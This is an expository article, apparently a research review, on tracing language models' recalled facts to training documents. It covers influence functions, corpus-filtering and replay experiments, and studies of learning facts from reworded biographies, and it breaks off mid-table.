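# Facts that language models recall without any single training document that states them

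## What it means to trace a recalled fact to a document

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Most of its training, called pretraining, consists of making these predictions over a very large collection of documents, such as web pages and encyclopedia articles. Each document slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, and is then no longer used. The finished model can recall many facts from its weights alone. For example, when asked for the capital of Poland, it will usually answer "Warsaw" with no reference text in the prompt.

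Training data attribution is the study of how to link such outputs to training documents. Developers want these links so they can find the source of an error or choose better data, and rights holders may want credit or payment. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to factual statements. They named the task fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that taught a model to make a particular assertion. They taught a pretrained model new facts from known sentences, then tried to find those sentences again. A plain word search, which did not use the model, found them more successfully than either of the two families of attribution methods they tested.

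Often no training document states a recalled fact in the form the model gives it, so tracing the fact takes more than looking up a reference. The training data may state the fact in other words, in another language, or with the relation reversed. The fact may also follow only from two documents combined, or the model may have guessed it from a name.

### Fact triples and two tests of recall

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). Public databases such as Wikidata hold millions of these triples, which researchers turn into test items using a sentence template for each relation. Here, a model recalls a fact if it gives the correct object from its weights, with no document in the prompt. This test does not show whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

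One way to test recall is free completion. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 97 relations, which turn a fact such as (Carleton College, country, USA) into the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The model continues the prompt, and a program checks its answer against the accepted names of the object, here the USA. Blind guessing scores close to zero because the model could write anything. Their three models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, got 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of the facts right.

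The other kind of test has the model choose among candidates. In *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), each of 7,731 facts comes with a list of possible objects. The tester puts each candidate into a template and compares the log-likelihoods the model assigns to the full sentences. In the paper's example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" gets −6.2 and the version with Bandar Seri Begawan gets −7.1. The model passes because the number nearer to zero marks the more probable sentence. LAMA, the older standard test, had the model fill in one blank, which excluded every answer that a model splits into several tokens. It also did not work for models that write from left to right, such as the GPT family. Its answers were unbalanced too, and 72% of the items about a place's continent had the answer "Antarctica".

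Both kinds of test misjudge some answers. Chang and colleagues' test counted "actor" as an error for Ricky Gervais because their database lists him as a comedian. A choice among candidates can instead overstate what a model knows, because the model only has to prefer the right object to the others on the list. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) filtered facts such as the one about Warsaw out of a model's training data, and the model started to pick Prague for the Czech Republic. They attribute this to the removal of a strong competitor, which would mean that the score improved without any new knowledge of Prague. They also count a fact as learned only if the correct object ranks first under all three templates for its relation, which is stricter than the benchmark's default.

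### Two questions about one answer

An invented corpus makes the next distinction easier to follow, and later sections return to it. Among millions of documents on other subjects it contains these:

- Document 1: "Ilse Varn was born in Tolmin."
- Document 2: "Tolmin is in Slovenia."

Ilse Varn is fictitious, and no other document in the corpus names her. After training, the model completes "Ilse Varn was born in" with "Tolmin". One can ask which documents contain this fact and which documents made the model produce it.

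A **supporting document** is a training document whose text entails the fact, whatever its effect on the model. Document 1 qualifies and document 2 does not. A reader can check this without running the model, though some cases are unclear. Chang and colleagues had 365 million passages, so they used a second language model as the judge. When they checked 200 of its judgments by hand, they found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Just over half of the errors were passages that imply a fact without strictly entailing it.

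An **influential document** is a training document that changed the model's probability of giving the answer, whatever its text contains. No amount of reading settles this; it takes an experiment on the model, or an estimate of how one would turn out. The two properties can come apart in either direction. If the corpus held a hundred copies of document 1, every copy would support the fact, and the loss of any single copy might make almost no difference. A page about some other Varn who lived in Tolmin would support nothing about Ilse, yet it could make "Tolmin" a likelier word after her surname. The gap is real in practice, as Chang and colleagues measured in their 8-billion-weight model. (They call the search for supporting documents "attribution" and the search for influential ones "influence". Since "attribution" is also the name of the whole field, papers on the subject are easy to misread.)

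### Word search

The standard tool for finding supporting documents is BM25, a ranking formula from information retrieval. It treats the query and each document as a bag of words, ignores word order, and adds up a contribution from every query word $t$ that occurs in document $d$:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{t} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

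Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in document $d$, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that is larger for words that are rarer in the corpus. The fraction $|d|/\text{avg}$ is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant $k$ controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much the score is reduced for long documents. For the query "Ilse Varn was born in Tolmin", the rare words "Ilse", "Varn" and "Tolmin" get most of the weight and "in" gets almost none, so document 1, which contains all three names, ranks first. The ranking is the same for every model, including one that was never trained on document 1, so BM25 reflects influence only by coincidence.

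### Leaving a document out

The direct way to find out what a document did is to delete it, train the model again from the start, and compare. Let $D$ be the training data, $\theta(D)$ the weights that training on $D$ produces, and $m$ some measurement on the model, such as the log-probability of "Tolmin" after "Ilse Varn was born in". The removal effect of a document $z$ is then

$$m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z)),$$

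and the same definition covers a set of documents. To rank a whole corpus this way, a researcher would need one complete training run per document. For Chang and colleagues' corpus that means 365 million runs.

Besides the compute it requires, retraining has the problem of randomness. Two models trained on the same data produce different outputs if their random seeds or data orders differ, which is called retraining noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and the effect of removing data as a change in that distribution. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on random subsets of their data. They found that the variance from noise was 0.39 times the variance from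 the choice of subset for a GPT-2 language model, and 3.43 times for a small image classifier.

Retraining is still the standard for judging methods that need less compute. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, often five times per subset to average over seeds, and correlate the measured outputs with those the method predicted. They run these tests at small scale. The tests also measure the effect of removing large groups of documents, and a method that predicts this fairly well could still be poor at predicting the effect of removing document 1 alone.

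### The influence function

An influence function estimates a removal effect without any retraining. The technique comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. It replaces the yes-or-no matter of whether a document is in the corpus with a dial. Suppose the $n$ training documents all carry weight $1/n$ in the average loss that training minimises, and give document $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$:

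$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\epsilon = -1/n$ document $z$ has dropped out. At a minimum the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how the best weights move as the dial turns, namely by $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$ per unit of $\epsilon$. The chain rule carries the movement over to the query, and a straight line from $\epsilon=0$ to $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the estimate. Without the constant factor $1/n$, the influence score in the form that Sindlinger and colleagues use is

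$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $q$ is the query, that is, the prompt together with the answer under study, and $z$ is the training document.
- $\theta^*$ stands for the weights of the finished model.
- $L$ is the loss, the negative log-probability of the text; for the query it counts the answer's tokens, so a lower loss means a more probable answer.
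- $\nabla L$ is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that records how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. The sign $\top$ turns the list on its side so that the product comes out as a single number.
- $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how sharply that loss curves in each direction, and its inverse $H^{-1}$ lets the weights move far where the loss is flat and only a little where it is steep.

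For a model with two weights, suppose the query gradient is (1, 0), the document gradient is (2, 5), and the loss has curvature 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The score is 1 × ¼ × 2 + 0 × 1 × 5 = 0.5. With 1,000 training documents, removing this one would raise the loss on the query by an estimated 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0005. The document's gradient is larger along the second weight, but that weight adds nothing to the score because the query gradient along it is zero.

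In this convention, a positive score means that the document helped the answer. Many papers, including the review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of increasing the document's weight. In those papers, a positive score means that the document was harmful.

The derivation makes assumptions that mostly fail for neural networks. It assumes that the loss has a single minimum and positive curvature in every direction, that the weights are exactly at that minimum, and that the removal is small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate. A language model's loss has many minima, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. In practice, researchers replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix with no negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal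 ("damping") so that the inverse exists.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between these scores and real retraining into five parts. First, the formula describes an adjustment that starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from random weights and may end at a different minimum. Second, damping acts as a penalty on moving far from the current weights. Third, because the original training stopped early, some of what retraining changes is the effect of training for longer. The other two parts, the straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse, are errors in calculating the score, and for most of the networks they were at least ten times smaller than the first three. Bae and colleagues conclude that the score is a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which is how the model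 would change if it lost this document while its predictions stayed close to what they are now. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adopted this target when they applied the method to large language models. A high score for document 1 therefore means that the finished model's answer is sensitive to it, but doesn't establish that a model trained without it would not know where Ilse Varn was born.

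The theory has improved since. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived influence functions without assuming a single minimum. In their derivation, influence functions approximate, for long training, the derivative taken through the actual sequence of training steps. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute that derivative exactly for one training run. They remove retraining noise by fixing the initial weights and the data order, so the output varies only with the weights given to the training data, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes. The result doesn't show what another seed would have produced. The method also takes a lot of compute when there are many queries, which is why Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

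The size of models and corpora forces further compromises. For GPT-2 small, a model of 124 million weights, the Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Practical methods compress the gradients and replace $H$ with an approximation that is easier to compute. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the index for their corpus still takes up 87 terabytes. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores the gradients more compactly and has reached a model of 70 billion weights, though with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples rather than a pretraining corpus. Both TrackStar and the scores of Sindlinger and colleagues also scale every gradient to length one, because long or odd documents would otherwise fill the top of each ranking. The resulting scores are cosines between −1 and 1. They can rank documents, but they no longer predict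 how much the loss would change, and the sum of several documents' scores is harder to interpret.

### One more training step

Chang and colleagues' model was too large to retrain, so they checked a document's influence with a one-step test they call "tail-patch". They take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single document with the pretraining settings, and record the change in the probability of the correct answer. They repeat this for each of the ten documents that a method ranks highest for a query, then average the results over all queries. The probability rose by an average of 2.11% for the documents TrackStar chose from the full corpus.

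The test actually updates the model, so it needs no Hessian and no assumption about minima. But it measures the effect of adding a document at the end of training, while the removal effect measures what happens when one is taken away. Pretraining had already gone through the corpus twice, so the test measures the effect of a third pass over a passage. If document 1 had already made the model nearly certain of Ilse Varn's birthplace, one more step on it could hardly raise the probability, and the document would score low even though it taught the model the fact. The test could also give a high score to a text that was never in the training data.

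### What the two documents leave open

Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments require that particular training examples carry the property under study, rather than that it emerge from interactions among many, a condition they call an idealisation. Document 1 seems to meet this condition when the prompt is "Ilse Varn was born in". The condition is harder to meet with other prompts, or when there are other ways to reach a right answer.

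- **A rewording.** The prompt is "The birthplace of Ilse Varn is". Document 1 supports the answer just as well as before, although the word "birthplace" does not occur in it. Did the model learn a fact from that sentence, or only the sentence?
- **A translation.** A Slovenian speaker asks "Kje se je rodila Ilse Varn?" and expects "v Tolminu". The question shares nothing with document 1 except her name, and even the town has a different ending.
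- **"Who was born in Tolmin?"** Document 1 entails the answer, but its words lead from the person to the town, and the model now has to go from the town to the person.
- **"In which country was Ilse Varn born?"** The answer, Slovenia, follows from documents 1 and 2 together and from neither alone. By the definition above it has no supporting document at all, even though anyone holding both could prove it.
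- **A guess from the surname.** Suppose the corpus also mentions dozens of Slovenians called Varn. A model trained without documents 1 and 2 might still answer "Slovenia" to the previous question. It would be right, and the influential documents would all be about other people.

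## Facts a model still recalls after the sentences stating them are removed

In the invented corpus, only document 1 gives Ilse Varn's birthplace, so deleting it and retraining the model would show whether recall depends on that document. Real facts are rarely so easy to test. Many sentences imply that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and if some stay in the corpus, a retrained model that still answers "Warsaw" proves very little. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tried to delete every sentence that could state any of hundreds of facts, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still recalled more than half of the facts the first had learned.

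### How the filter works

They ran the experiment on two corpora, a 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus (public-domain and openly licensed text) and English Wikipedia (4.8 billion tokens). The models used the GPT-2 medium architecture (about 356 million weights), and the facts came from BEAR. The procedure had five steps.

1. Count, for each fact, the sentences that name both its subject and its object. This is called co-occurrence. Keep the facts with at least ten such sentences, since a model could hardly have learned the others. That left 601 of the 7,731 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.
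2. Train a model on the full corpus and note which of these facts it learned by the strict criterion of all three templates.
3. For each learned fact, delete every sentence that names both entities.
4. If either entity occurs in fewer than 30,000 sentences, delete the sentences that name it alone as well. Names as common as "France" keep theirs, because deleting them all would change what the corpus is about.
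5. Train a new model on the remaining text, from the same initial weights but with the data in a different order.

A program recognised the entities by matching whole words against names, aliases and demonyms such as "Polish". It could not distinguish names such as Mexico City and Mexico, so Sindlinger and colleagues dropped 13 facts per corpus. The filter deleted 0.61% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.20% of those in Wikipedia. The same filter, applied to Ilse Varn's birthplace, would delete document 1 and also document 2, because "Tolmin" is a rare name.

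### How many facts survived

Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. These drops can understate how many facts were lost, because each fact gained cancels one lost. The study's appendix gives the joint counts, which use the same criterion as the accuracies. The totals below for each model are sums of those counts.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
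|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Learned by the full model | 113 | 659 |
| Kept by the filtered model | 61 | 398 |
| Lost by the filtered model | 52 | 261 |
| Gained by the filtered model | 30 | 158 |
| Total for the filtered model | 91 | 556 |

The filtered model kept 54% of the learned facts on Common Corpus and 60% on Wikipedia. The 3.7-point drop on Common Corpus is the net result of losing 52 facts and gaining 30, out of 601. Uniform guessing can't explain the facts it kept, since guessing would get fewer than one of the 601 right under all three templates on average.

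A fact counts as "kept" if the correct object still ranks first. If the full model scored that object far above the alternatives, filtering may have narrowed the gap a lot without changing the ranking.

The losses were relatively larger in a smaller version of the experiment, which trained GPT-2 small on 1.3 billion tokens of Common Corpus. The model had learned 73 facts before filtering. After filtering, it lost 40 of them and gained 12 others, a drop of 9.1 points. A smaller corpus may provide fewer other ways to learn the same answer, but the model was also smaller, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reason.

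### The gains and retraining noise

The 30 gains on Common Corpus are odd, because the filter did nothing to help the model learn these facts. The full model had got them wrong, so the filter did not target the sentences stating them. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between candidate answers, as with Prague and Warsaw. The other possible explanation is retraining noise, since the two models read their data in different orders.

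The experiment used one seed and trained one model of each kind per corpus, so it can't separate these explanations, but the counts give a rough range for the filter's effect. Noise should produce about as many losses as gains, because neither of two models trained on the same text has an advantage. If all 30 gains were noise, then about 30 of the 52 losses would be noise too, and the filter would have caused only 22. If interference explains all the gains, the filter could have caused all 52. So roughly 19% to 46% of the learned facts depended on the deleted text, and the same arithmetic gives 16% to 40% for Wikipedia. Training a second model on the full corpus in a new order would narrow the range considerably.

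### Replaying a short stretch of training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated their runs, which was practical because they retrained only a short stretch. They used the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models with published training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They replaced some training documents with unrelated ones and kept the rest in their original order. Then, starting from an early checkpoint, they reran the next 500 training steps for the smaller model and the next 150 for the larger.

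The test for whether a swap suppressed learning used items that the model had learned in just that stretch. An item counted as learned in the stretch if the model answered it incorrectly at every earlier checkpoint, then correctly at the end of the stretch and at every checkpoint after that, up to a set later one.

Replays differed even when no document had changed, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to the way training is distributed across processors. This noise can be large, as their multiple-choice results show. The model had answered all the target questions correctly in the run used to select them, but in unmodified replays it got only 78.0% to 89.8% right, depending on the model size and the benchmark. A separate experiment used questions that the model still got wrong when they were selected, and in unmodified replays it got 11.9% to 21.3% of those right.

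So roughly a tenth to a fifth of the answers changed even though the data stayed the same. These answers are probably less stable than a finished model's, because the model had only just learned them or was about to learn them. Still, the filter may not have caused all 52 losses on Common Corpus.

In the first of their two studies of factual knowledge, Nadkarni and colleagues tested 62 to 367 ParaRel facts per stretch. ParaRel is a collection of Wikidata triples with templates. They first replaced every document that named both of a fact's entities, 0.5% to 4.7% of the total. Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score from always choosing the relation's most common object. They then replaced every document that named either entity, 17.3% to 43.7% of the total. This completely suppressed learning of the tested facts at both model sizes, and accuracy on all other facts hardly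 changed.

They also tried the reverse, taking documents that named both entities from the next stretch of training and showing them to the model earlier. The model then learned many, but not all, of the corresponding facts early.

In this study, the model's weights still reflected all the text it was trained on before the checkpoint, including sentences that stated the fact. A model close to learning a fact might need only a little more text about one of the entities. This could explain the facts that survived removal here, but not those in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues, who filtered the whole corpus.

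The second study used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from the science benchmarks OpenBookQA and SciQ. Many of these questions, such as what herpetologists study, have no pair of named entities to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues instead replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question. They ranked the documents with either BM25 or Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which compares numerical representations of the question and document. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

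| Model and benchmark | Unmodified replay | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Every replacement lowered accuracy, by up to 41.5 points, but none brought it near the baseline. Raising the number to 2,000 documents per question changed little in exploratory runs. Nadkarni and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge a sample of the matched documents from both studies. Depending on the dataset and the method, 9.8% to 61.3% of them contained enough information to answer the question. The effect of removing such a set therefore comes from both supporting documents and many others that are only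 on the same topic.

### What influence scores returned for the lost facts

The facts lost in the filtering experiment are a fair test of influence scores, because there is at least some evidence that the model needed the deleted text. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues searched a pool of the deleted sentences and five million sentences from the rest of the corpus. They ranked the sentences by their influence on a statement of the fact minus their influence on the same statement with a wrong object. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences for Common Corpus and 26% for Wikipedia named both entities.

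These figures somewhat understate how well the scores did, because for rarer entities the filter had also deleted sentences that name only one of the fact's two entities, and those do not count as hits here. A closer analysis of the Wikipedia model used K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices. Of the sentences it ranked in the top ten, 66% named only one of the fact's entities and 19% named both. For (Paris, capital of, France), a typical high-ranking sentence would mention Paris but not France.

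Such sentences could be influential, since every mention of "Paris" makes the word a little more probable as an answer. In replays by Nadkarni and colleagues, learning stopped completely only when documents with single mentions were also removed. But part of the result comes from the method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. They did not delete the top-ranked sentences alone and retrain, so the effect of removing these sentences is unknown.

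If a model still recalls a fact after the sentences stating it are removed, those sentences can't be used to check whether a tracing method finds the right sources, because the model answered correctly without them.

### Right answers with no matching sentence

Another way to look for such facts is to leave the corpus alone and test the ones whose entities never share a sentence. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 to 432 million weights on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that named both entities of each BEAR fact. They then fitted a curve for the probability of a right answer after $x$ such sentences:

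$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $L_0$ is the error that remains no matter how often the fact occurs, $x_0$ sets the starting point of the curve, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly a given model improves with more sentences. The best fit had $L_0 = 0.00$ and $x_0 = 0.88$. At $x = 0$ the fitted curve gives a 12% chance of a right answer, while guessing at random from the candidate lists, which average about 32 entries, would succeed only a few per cent of the time.

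The 12% is approximate because it comes from a fitted curve that fits badly for facts with many sentences. For the larger of the two GPT-2 models, $\alpha$ is 0.098, so the formula gives about 55% at 1,000 sentences and 72% at 100,000, but the model's measured accuracy on facts with 1,024 or more sentences was 87.5%.

The counts from Sindlinger and colleagues support the same conclusion without relying on a curve. Under the strict three-template criterion, their full Wikipedia model got 13.4% of all 7,731 facts right, or about 1,036. Of these, 659 had at least ten co-occurrences, so about 377 had fewer, which is 8% of the 4,510 facts in that group. On Common Corpus, the model got about 278 facts right, and about 165 of them, more than half, had fewer than ten co-occurrences. The model can get some of these facts right without knowing anything about the subject, because in some BEAR relations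 one candidate object is common in the corpus and the others never appear.

### Why facts survive

Christoph and colleagues offer three explanations for how a model can answer correctly when no matching sentence was found in its training data: the count missed some sentences, other facts contained useful information, or the model made an educated guess. All three could also explain why a model still recalls some facts after filtering, though not equally well for every kind of fact.

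String matching misses many mentions of an entity. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) annotated all of English Wikipedia with the entities that each passage mentions, including indirect mentions. For example, an article about the quarterback Josh Allen calls his team "the Buffalo Bills" once, and later "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". Of the 400 million mentions marked, links and a program that recognises names account for at most 318 million. At least 82 million, a fifth, came only from a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. Adding more aliases to a string search only partly helps, because it also brings in wrong matches, such as the city of Buffalo. The precision of string search fell as low as 27% as it returned more passages, while the precision of search by annotated entity stayed above 97%.

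For rare entities, however, missed pronouns explain less of the remaining recall. Suppose the corpus also contained "Ilse Varn was a glassmaker. She moved to Slovenia as a child." The filter deletes the first sentence because it contains her rare name. The second can stay if Slovenia is a common name, but without the first, the model can't learn anything about Ilse Varn from it. Missed nicknames have a similar problem, because the filter also deletes the sentence that connects the nickname to her full name. Gottesman and colleagues also found that models learn facts better when the text names the entities explicitly, so the mentions a filter misses are probably less useful to the model than the ones it catches.

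When two entities each appear in more than 30,000 sentences, the filter deletes only the sentences that name both. If France and Paris are both above that limit, the filter keeps the passage "France is a country in western Europe. Its capital is Paris," because neither sentence names both. A model that reads the two sentences together can still learn the capital of France. Filtering by document, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, would remove this passage, but it would also delete far more unrelated text.

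A model can also answer from a prior, meaning a preference for certain objects regardless of the subject. The requirement of ten co-occurrences does not rule this out, because a model that answers "English" for every person's language is right about many well-documented people. In the replays, accuracy stayed far above the score for always giving the most common object, so this simplest kind of prior was not the main reason for the correct answers. The comparison does not rule out guesses based on the subject's name, such as "Italy" for a person with an Italian surname.

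Transfer from related facts is harder to judge. A sentence about the Polish parliament in Warsaw would help, but the filter deletes it because it contains both "Polish" and "Warsaw". Sentences that together link Warsaw to Poland through a third entity can remain, such as one that puts Warsaw in Masovia and another that puts Masovia in Poland. Training on more examples of the same relation does not seem to help much. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the deleted ParaRel documents with documents that expressed the same relation between other entities, accuracy fell about as much as with random replacements.

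Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may miss some names, but they do not report how common the entities are in the facts the model still recalls. If most of the 61 facts on Common Corpus concern names like France and Paris, the model most likely learned them properly because enough text remained. Recall of facts about rare subjects would suggest guessing, since the filter left almost no text about those subjects.

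## Facts learned from many rewordings

A model that has memorised document 1 word for word can complete "Ilse Varn was born in" with "Tolmin". It may still fail on "The birthplace of Ilse Varn is", because it may have learned to predict "Tolmin" from the words just before it, or from anything earlier in the document, without linking the town to the person. If the training data states the fact in several ways, these cues differ between texts, and the name becomes the most reliable cue. Researchers can test this with invented people, because they write every sentence about them.

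### One biography or several

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and the employer determined a sixth attribute, the work city. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence came from a pool of about 50 templates. They pretrained GPT-2-style models from scratch on everyone's biographies, then trained them further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?". They tested the models on the same questions about the other half. The models had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

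With one biography per person and a fixed sentence order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time, yet answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of its successes were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model, with 682 million weights, went through the biographies 1,350 times and also failed. The results changed when each person had more than one version:

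| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One biography, random sentence order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed sentence order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Reordering the same sentences helped more than rewording them in a fixed order, so "many rewordings" is a slightly misleading name for the effect. The benefit seems to come from changing the context around each attribute.

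Later work supports the finding that models can answer questions about facts they have seen in several wordings. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) recreated the experiment with five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. Their models, with 124 to 774 million weights, correctly answered 93% to 97% of single-fact questions about people who did not appear in the training questions. They did not test whether models fail when trained on only one wording. For larger models, Allen-Zhu and Li mention their own follow-up, with 1 billion weights and 20 million people, and another group's confirmation on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion weights.

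One wording was also enough in two cases. In the first, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving them for later. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, although it had seen only one biography of each person. In the second, they added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities. The original people still had one biography each, and the model saw no questions about them, but accuracy on them rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. General text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect, so the extra text apparently has to resemble the biographies.

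A model can also fail to recall facts that it saw in five wordings. For some people in the training data, Karmim and colleagues added text that combined two facts, and this text made up 70% of the mix. In the worst case, accuracy on single facts about everyone else fell to 37%, though the mix still included five biographies of each person. They suspect that the extra text diluted the biographies.

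### Where the model stores an attribute

To find out why variety helps, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at each position in a text. They kept the model's weights fixed, apart from a small adjustment to the layer that turns words into numbers, and trained probes to predict each attribute from the hidden states at different points in a biography.

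In the models trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Always guessing the most common employer would have scored 1.5%. The models seem to have learned something like "the person with this birthday, this university and this major works at Meta", and a question that gives only the name supplies none of those details.

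With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe was right 99.9% of the time before the text had mentioned any attribute, so the model had linked the employer to the name. The accuracies of a second kind of probe, which received only the name, closely followed the models' accuracies on questions. That correlation matters because a probe alone shows only that information is present in the hidden state, and the model might not use it.

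*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied text as necessary for a model to gain knowledge rather than just memorise. In its version, no fact follows from any other, so a model can't reach a right answer by reasoning.

### What each exposure adds

The biography experiments compare finished models, whereas Chang, Park and colleagues (2024; not the Chang of the TrackStar study) followed the learning step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars. The model saw the same passage ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, ten paraphrases at the same intervals, or one passage once.

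After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a short phrase at the end of a test sentence. Some test sentences repeated the passage verbatim, others reworded it, and a third type required the model to combine several sentences from the passage.

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then sank again. The jump was largest at the first exposure. It was also larger in the 7-billion-weight model than in the smaller one, but it did not grow as pretraining went on. To describe the forgetting, Chang, Park and colleagues computed $R(t)$, the share of the total gain that remained $t$ steps after the peak that followed the last exposure. It fell roughly as

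$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

so every doubling of the elapsed time costs the same share of the gain. The constant $a$ measures how quickly the model forgets.

Duplicates produced larger jumps than paraphrases, even on reworded test sentences, but by step 2,000 both had led to about the same improvement. Chang, Park and colleagues say this is because models forget duplicated text faster, and suggest this is one reason why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models.

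Their figures support this better early in training than later. In a 7-billion-weight model after 170 billion training tokens, $a$ on reworded sentences was 0.24 for duplicates and 0.20 for paraphrases. The values were 0.25 and 0.23 after 500 billion tokens, and both were 0.21 after 1.5 trillion. For sentences that combined information, the last checkpoint forgot faster after paraphrases (0.19) than after duplicates (0.16).

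Repetition did much better here than in the biography experiments, probably in part because OLMo had already read a lot of varied text about other entities, which may have helped in the way the celebrities did. The tests were also easier, because a reworded test sentence still contained plenty of context from the passage, while Allen-Zhu and Li's questions gave only a name. Chang, Park and colleagues also did not have the models generate answers, and a higher log-probability does not guarantee that a model would answer correctly.

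Chang, Park and colleagues hypothesize that this decay could also explain why models know so little about rare subjects. If a fact appears too seldom, the gain from one document may disappear before another repeats the fact, and further training would not help.

### Text that teaches more than co-occurrence

A model can answer a plain question about a fact and still have learned little more than which words go together. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on 20 pairs of invented facts, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lion. The "narrative" version of the text stated each fact directly in ten wordings, while the "referencing" version gave it only through a temporary label. A referencing passage using real names would state that London is red, Paris is green and Rome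 is blue, and then that the capital of France is green.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. The last column is for questions such as whether Copperton's famous animal runs faster than another city's.

| Model and training text | Plain question | Multiple choice | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, narrative | 100 | 58.2 | 65.0 |
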